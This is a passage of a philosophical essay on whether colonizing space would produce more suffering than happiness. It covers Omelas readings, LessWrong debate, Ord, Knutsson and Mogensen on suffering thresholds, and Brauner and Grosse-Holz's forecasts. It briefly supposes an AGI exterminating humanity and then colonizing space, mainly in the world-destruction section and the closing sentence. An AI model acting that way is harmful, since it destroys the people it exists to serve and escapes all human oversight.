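In *Far From Omelas*, Vinding (2022) compares the city with today's world. Millions of children die every year from preventable causes. People kill billions of land animals and trillions of aquatic animals, often painfully, and suffering in the wild is greater still. Vinding considers this far worse than Omelas because the suffering is so widespread and serves no greater good. He concludes that people who would walk away from Omelas cannot defend spreading similar conditions beyond Earth.

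This is better evidence of a bad ratio than anything in Tomasik's essay, because it concerns suffering that already exists. But it is evidence about a colonized future only if that future resembles the present. Bostrom expects post-humans to live much better than we do, and Tomasik expects most of them to be digital.

Some readers think Omelas is not mainly about a moral bargain. In Typebar Magazine's *Three Walks Back to Omelas*, Alexander B. Joy argues that the child is a prop, used to show that readers find misery easier to believe in than joy. On his reading, those who walk away are rejecting the idea that happiness requires somebody to suffer. Häberli (2025) makes a similar case in *Omelas Is Perfectly Misread*, pointing out that after describing the child, the narrator asks whether the citizens are now more credible, not whether the bargain is right.

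Häberli admits that Le Guin's own account is a problem for this reading, since she credited James's lost soul as her source and called it "the dilemma of the American conscience". Toby Tremlett replied that people can use fiction as a thought experiment however they like. That seems right, and Tomasik's argument depends only on readers rejecting such a city, whatever Le Guin intended.

The alternative reading matters more for his forecast. If people find a happy world hard to believe until someone adds a victim, they may also find grim predictions about space more convincing than they should. This is a reason to ask how the suffering would come about, though it doesn't refute any particular prediction.

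### The LessWrong exchange of July 2013

People were soon discussing the essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, a post there, lukeprog (2013) wrote that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones, and "therefore" think that nearly all potential value lies in the vast populations of the far future. Adriano Mannino, whom Tomasik thanks in the Omelas essay for inspiring part of it, objected to the "therefore", and lukeprog removed it. Mannino said people can care equally about everyone who will ever live without thinking it urgent to create more people.

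Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation defended the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future, said in the discussion that he had assumed without argument that a future in which humans have great influence would be good. He thought someone who disagreed could still accept that making the long-term future go as well as possible matters most, and Mannino did accept this.

Mannino had also written that an expanding population would "inevitably" include miserable lives. Another commenter replied that a superintelligent singleton, such as a friendly AI, could guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. The commenter added that colonization could do enormous good without population growth, because existing people could go on living after the solar system ran out of usable energy.

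Mannino answered that a singleton is not guaranteed and may not be friendly if there is one. He said he had meant an astronomical number of miserable lives "in expectation", which is a much weaker claim. If there were a 1 per cent chance of failure, and failure made one life in a million miserable, the expected number of miserable lives among 10³⁸ people would be 10³⁰. The expected number of happy lives could still be a hundred million times greater.

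The singleton argument shows that Tomasik was too quick to say that nobody could ever make the risk low enough. Even someone with a lexical threshold view could be satisfied by a reliable guarantee that every mind, including any suffering subroutines, would stay above the threshold. The commenter showed that such a guarantee is possible, but not that it is likely.

The suggestion about longer lives avoids the question of whether creating happy people is valuable, but it does not remove the risk of terrible suffering. In a separate discussion about preserving people for future revival, Tomasik worried that whoever revived them might ignore their wishes and keep them in a terrible existence for a very long time (*All of Brian_Tomasik's Comments + Replies*).

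### When expected happiness exceeds expected suffering

One commenter on LessWrong reported that even Tomasik thought the future's expected happiness would be 2 to 50 times its expected suffering, if pleasure was weighed against pain at ordinary rates. Tomasik agreed that this range seemed reasonable, but called the ordinary rates "insane", something like accepting a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own exchange rate, he wrote, the future was almost guaranteed to be negative in expectation.

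Let *S* be expected suffering at ordinary rates and *r* the factor by which expected happiness exceeds it. Someone who gives suffering *w* times the ordinary weight values the future at

*rS* − *wS* = (*r* − *w*)*S*

This is negative whenever *w* is greater than *r*. If happiness is twice suffering, giving suffering three times its ordinary weight makes the future bad on balance. If happiness is 50 times suffering, the weight must be more than 50. So within Tomasik's range, the sign changes at a weight between 2 and 50.

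His own weight for the worst suffering is far higher than that. Three weeks contain about 30,000 minutes, and he wanted at least a billion minutes of happy life in return for one minute of burning at the stake, which is at least 33,000 times the ordinary rate. Even if he applied this weight to only 0.15 per cent of expected suffering, and ordinary rates to the rest, the suffering would cancel out happiness 50 times as great.

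Tomasik's range of 2 to 50 also makes it less obvious that Omelas has a better ratio of happiness to suffering than a colonized future. If every minute of the child's life were as bad as medieval torture, it would take about 4,000 to 30,000 happy citizens to make up for it at ordinary rates. A city of ten thousand would then have between a third and 2.3 times as much happiness as suffering, which is mostly worse than Tomasik's range for the future. If the child's misery were only a hundredth as intense, the ratio would be between 33 and 230, which is mostly better.

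His exchange rate also helps explain a remark he made in another discussion about a world of seven billion very happy people and one person who is tortured. Tomasik did not reject this world outright, but called the choice between it and seven billion mildly happy people a much harder dilemma than one involving a papercut. At a billion to one, seven billion people could be enough to outweigh the torture, whereas the thousands in Omelas are far too few.

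Someone in the LessWrong thread pointed out that by "insane" Tomasik just meant very different from his own rate, and that he admitted having no reason to favour his own over other people's. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* gives one argument for weighting suffering more heavily, which is that for most of us, no single happy event is worth an equal number of minutes of torture. Shulman explains this by evolution, since an animal can lose all its future offspring in a single event, but the best event gives it only a chance of starting one pregnancy. But ordinary rates already allow for this, because they require thousands of good minutes for each minute of torture.

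Mannino suggested that people use rates closer to Tomasik's when they are clearly choosing for the sake of others. The other commenter disagreed, arguing that people do not usually put down a pet in temporary pain if it can recover and live happily, and that they support having children whose lives will contain some pain. Most of the commenter's examples involve suffering much milder than torture, so they are weak evidence about Tomasik's rate. The strongest example was that people do not consider one instance of torture worse than many deaths that deprive people of happy lives.

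## The dispute since 2013 over outweighing and over securing the future

In February 2013, four months before Tomasik's essay, Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* to try to persuade some of his friends in the effective altruism movement to give up negative utilitarianism. He was sympathetic to utilitarianism in general and attacked only the idea that suffering matters more than happiness.

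### Whether negative utilitarians should destroy the world

Ord's best-known objection dates to 1958, when R. N. Smart argued that a negative utilitarian should support destroying the world, even violently, because this would cause less suffering than letting ordinary life go on. Ord adds that most people want humanity to continue because they see something good in it, and a strict negative utilitarian cannot give that reason.

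Knutsson (2016) replied that Ord's own kind of view has a similar problem, since it seems to imply that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with happier beings. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes a paradise with no suffering, in which someone could kill all the inhabitants and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that this person should do so. Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would be right in practice under either classical or negative utilitarianism. His reasons are that suffering beings could evolve again, aliens might colonize space instead, and the most likely means of killing everyone, artificial general intelligence, might go on to create far more sentient beings than it killed.

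Knutsson concludes that objections of this kind are at least as strong against classical utilitarianism. This answers Ord well, but not someone who rejects both theories because they can require mass killing. Vinding's reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, is more useful here because it points out that people can give suffering special weight and also hold other values that forbid destroying the world. Opponents of colonization have an easier answer, because staying on Earth kills nobody. But if they think nothing can outweigh the worst suffering, they may still have to say that a painless end to all life would be a better outcome than a future that contains any such suffering.

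Ord's main objection is that giving suffering extra weight can mean rejecting trades that benefit everyone. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to their own well-being. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight has to call this trade bad. Knutsson replies that everyday examples, such as going to the gym, often exchange some suffering now for less suffering later. That may be true of gyms, but it doesn't address a case in which the reward is happiness.

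Ord's objection applies to colonists who have bad days in lives they are glad to live, but it is much weaker for starving animals or suffering subroutines, because the happiness would go to others.

### From torture to headaches

Lexical threshold views face a different problem. Imagine a long series of pains that begins with torture and ends with a mild headache, each barely milder than the one before. A simplified version of Ord's argument goes like this:

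1. For any pain in the series, it is worse for some larger number of people to suffer the next pain down.
2. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.
3. So some number of mild headaches is worse than one person's torture.
4. Enough happiness can outweigh any number of mild headaches.
5. So enough happiness can outweigh torture.

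If the series has 100 steps, and each requires ten times as many sufferers as the last, it ends with 10¹⁰⁰ people with headaches.

Someone who believes in a threshold has to reject step 1, 2 or 4. Most would reject step 1 and so have to say that somewhere in the series there is a pain so bad that no number of people suffering a barely milder one would be worse. Ord finds this very strange, since it seems to make a slight increase in pain infinitely worse. Knutsson answers that the defender only has to say that no number of the milder pains is worse, without bringing in infinity. He also thinks the threshold can be vague, just as losing a single hair never seems to make someone bald, but some people are bald. Vagueness would explain why nobody can say which step in the series fails, though the defender still has to deny that every step holds.

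Some defenders suppose that the happiness needed to make up for a pain grows without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. Making up for a pain just below it might already take 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. This makes the threshold seem less abrupt, but it doesn't help with a choice between two kinds of suffering. To spare one person an hour of pain just above the threshold, the defender would still have to let a trillion people suffer pain just below it.

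Knutsson also suggests that one could reject step 4 by putting a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than a million units, it could outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but not two million. But enough headaches would also add up to two million, so severe suffering would not be the only kind that happiness couldn't outweigh. A ceiling would also make colonization look worse the further it went. If a fixed share of colonists suffered, total suffering would keep growing with the population long after extra happiness had stopped adding much value.

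### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

A threshold also follows from premises that many people would accept without having thresholds in mind. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, starts with three assumptions about populations. We can always say that one population is at least as good as another. This ranking is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. And people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. He then adds two more controversial premises:

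- Some number *m* of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Adding good lives makes the world worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only just below that level.

If one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of slightly bad lives, then *m* tortured lives would be at least as good as *mk* slightly bad ones. But *m* tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, by the first premise. So even a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

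By the second premise, for any number of wonderful lives, there is some number of slightly bad lives such that adding both groups would be worse than adding nobody. Replacing the slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes the outcome worse still. So no number of wonderful lives can make up for one tortured life.

Mogensen does not say we should accept this conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since some future lives will almost certainly be that bad.

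Giving up the assumption that we can compare any two populations doesn't help much, because the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives cannot be compensated for. Mogensen suggests ten billion as a reasonable figure, and cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. With that many people, one tortured life in every 10¹⁸ would be enough to reach ten billion.

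Anyone convinced by the series from torture to headaches will reject Mogensen's first premise, because a similar series leads from tortured lives to slightly bad ones. They then have to accept that ten billion lives of unbroken agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living, a conclusion many philosophers find repugnant.

Rejecting the second premise means accepting that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen thinks this could matter a great deal for animals, because most wild animals die young and their brief lives may fall just short of being worth living. A few excellent human lives could then justify terraforming planets that would be full of such animals. But this replaces the threshold for suffering with one for happiness, and a series of slightly less excellent lives would raise the same problem again.

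Mogensen doesn't think people's reactions to Omelas support a threshold. He suggests that readers sympathize with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, not because they think its happiness is too small to make up for the misery. Leaving doesn't help the child, after all. His objection disappears when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city doesn't depend on the child's suffering, although rescuing the child would destroy the city. Ord similarly notes that a utopia founded on forced suffering would seem wrong even if it contained less suffering than the alternative.

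The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite reaction to William James's version. He still objects when the suffering is not a means to anyone's happiness. People who react as Mogensen does could reject Omelas but accept suffering in space that was only a side effect.

### Whether adding up welfare settles the question

The claim that enough happiness must outweigh any suffering assumes that welfare behaves like ordinary numbers, where a large enough positive number cancels any negative one. Some utilitarians instead describe each outcome with a pair (*S*, *H*), where *S* counts cases of catastrophic suffering and *H* measures everything else. They combine two outcomes by adding the *S*s and adding the *H*s. When they compare outcomes, they prefer the one with the lower *S* and use *H* only to break ties. An empty world (0, 0) is then better than (1, 10¹⁰⁰), because no amount of happiness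 makes up for one case of catastrophic suffering. The theory is still impartial, adds up everyone's welfare and tells people to choose the best total.

A more sophisticated defence of outweighing appeals to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the foundation of expected-utility theory. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some numerical utility. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is paradise, B an empty world and C a world with catastrophic suffering, a believer in thresholds prefers B to any such gamble, however small the chance of C, and so rejects continuity. They can keep the other three axioms, and nobody can lead them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own standards.

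Someone can accept continuity and still reject outweighing. The theorem does not determine how quickly utility rises with happiness, so Knutsson's ceiling is compatible with all four axioms.

But rejecting continuity has odd results when there is risk, as there is with colonization. Someone who believes in thresholds would have to give up any amount of happiness to reduce the chance of catastrophic suffering even slightly. They would even have to choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream by working out which was less likely to lead to such suffering.

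Some defenders of thresholds use a thought experiment to argue that utilitarians not only can but should reject outweighing. They imagine a perfectly rational being who cares only about its own pleasure and pain, and who will live through every life in the world. If this being would refuse 70 years of the worst conceivable torture no matter how much bliss followed, they argue, then the same trade is also bad for the world. Because one being experiences both the torture and the bliss, nobody can reject the trade merely by calling it unfair.

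One objection is that people might refuse 10¹⁰ years of bliss and 10¹⁰⁰ years with equal confidence, which suggests that they are not grasping the numbers. Another is that if no amount of bliss can make up for such intense torture, it should not matter whether the torture lasts 70 years or 70 minutes, yet many people would find the shorter version less obviously unacceptable. A third is that no one knows how good engineered bliss could be. A defender can reply that feeling such bliss might change a person's values without making them wiser.

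These objections make it hard to tell whether outweighing torture would take an infinite amount of bliss or an enormous but finite one. For colonization the difference may not matter. Bostrom's 10³⁸ people, living continuously for ten billion years, would have 10⁴⁸ years of life in total. If outweighing each victim's torture required 10¹⁰⁰ years of bliss, a civilization of that size could not outweigh the torture of even one victim.

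### Tomasik's own changes of view

Tomasik also moved between these positions. In an appendix to the Omelas essay, he says that in 2013 he came to think that happiness and life have no intrinsic value. He insisted that this was not a depressed view and that he was probably happier than most people. By 2022 he again felt that happiness had a tiny bit of intrinsic value, though he thought that even vast quantities of it could not outweigh extreme suffering.

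Another of Ord's objections applies to the 2013 view. Ord imagines a utopia about to lose nearly all its love and joy, leaving its people with only muzak and potatoes for pleasure. If nobody would suffer from the loss, someone who gives happiness no value has no reason to prevent it. Under his later view, Tomasik would have a reason, but that view makes no practical difference to colonization as long as he expects extreme suffering there. He did say he cared somewhat about what other people value, which gave him an indirect reason to value happiness and life.

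### What future agents will want

People who think happiness can outweigh suffering still need to know how much of each to expect. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagined today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread across space. Happiness outweighed suffering in their model when they weighted each species by its number of neurons, but not when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They then made a more general argument about what future agents will want.

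Such agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, something we neither like nor dislike, such as paperclips, or exactly what we think is bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the last unlikely, because few of the many possible goals are the direct opposite of ours. If they are right, powerful agents will probably create many more minds designed for happiness than for misery.

This is a good reason not to expect much deliberate cruelty, but most of the suffering on Tomasik's list would be a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that by-products could outweigh good intentions. They think it plausible that this won't happen, because minds designed for happiness would produce much more welfare from the same resources than tools designed for work, whether the tools' welfare was good or bad.

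Suppose a civilization spends 1 per cent of its resources on happy minds and the rest on tools that suffer, and each unit spent on happy minds produces a thousand times as much happiness as a unit spent on tools produces suffering. Total happiness would then be about ten times total suffering, within Tomasik's range of 2 to 50. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that colonization has negative expected value only for people who put relatively strong weight on preventing bad things. They add that people who would walk away from Omelas might also walk away from the present world.

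Critics who focus on suffering also dispute the forecast. They point out that a longtermist may think a good future needs many things together, such as knowledge, friendship and contact with reality, while a terrible one needs only pain. On that view, many futures could contain a lot that is bad and little that is good, even if nobody wanted this. The argument should worry people who think value is complicated, but not classical utilitarians who think happiness is as simple as pain.

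The critics also doubt that moral progress will protect new kinds of victims. Someone in 1921 who expected progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. The critics think the civilizations that spread furthest are likely to be ones that favour creating more life, whatever the suffering involved. In a rough estimate of how much existing suffering colonists might relieve, Brauner and Grosse-Holz had assumed that future agents would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to opposite ones. The critics put the ratio at 10 at most, and that change alone reverses the result.

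In their calculation about wild animals, a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets adds, on average, one Earth's worth of suffering. That would cancel out the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering on Earth, if both lasted equally long.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect that a civilization that survives long enough to colonize space will be good at cooperating. Phil Torres argued in 2018 that colonists would instead split into many species and fight endless wars. Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that beings no longer shaped by natural selection would lose the drives behind such wars.

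Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like Tomasik, consider the chance that worse colonists would replace humanity. They think this chance should make pessimists considerably less negative about preventing extinction. Their critics answer that other colonists might not do much more harm, partly because a new intelligent species on Earth might take millions of years to evolve and would therefore reach less of the expanding universe. But an AI that had killed off humanity could set out immediately.
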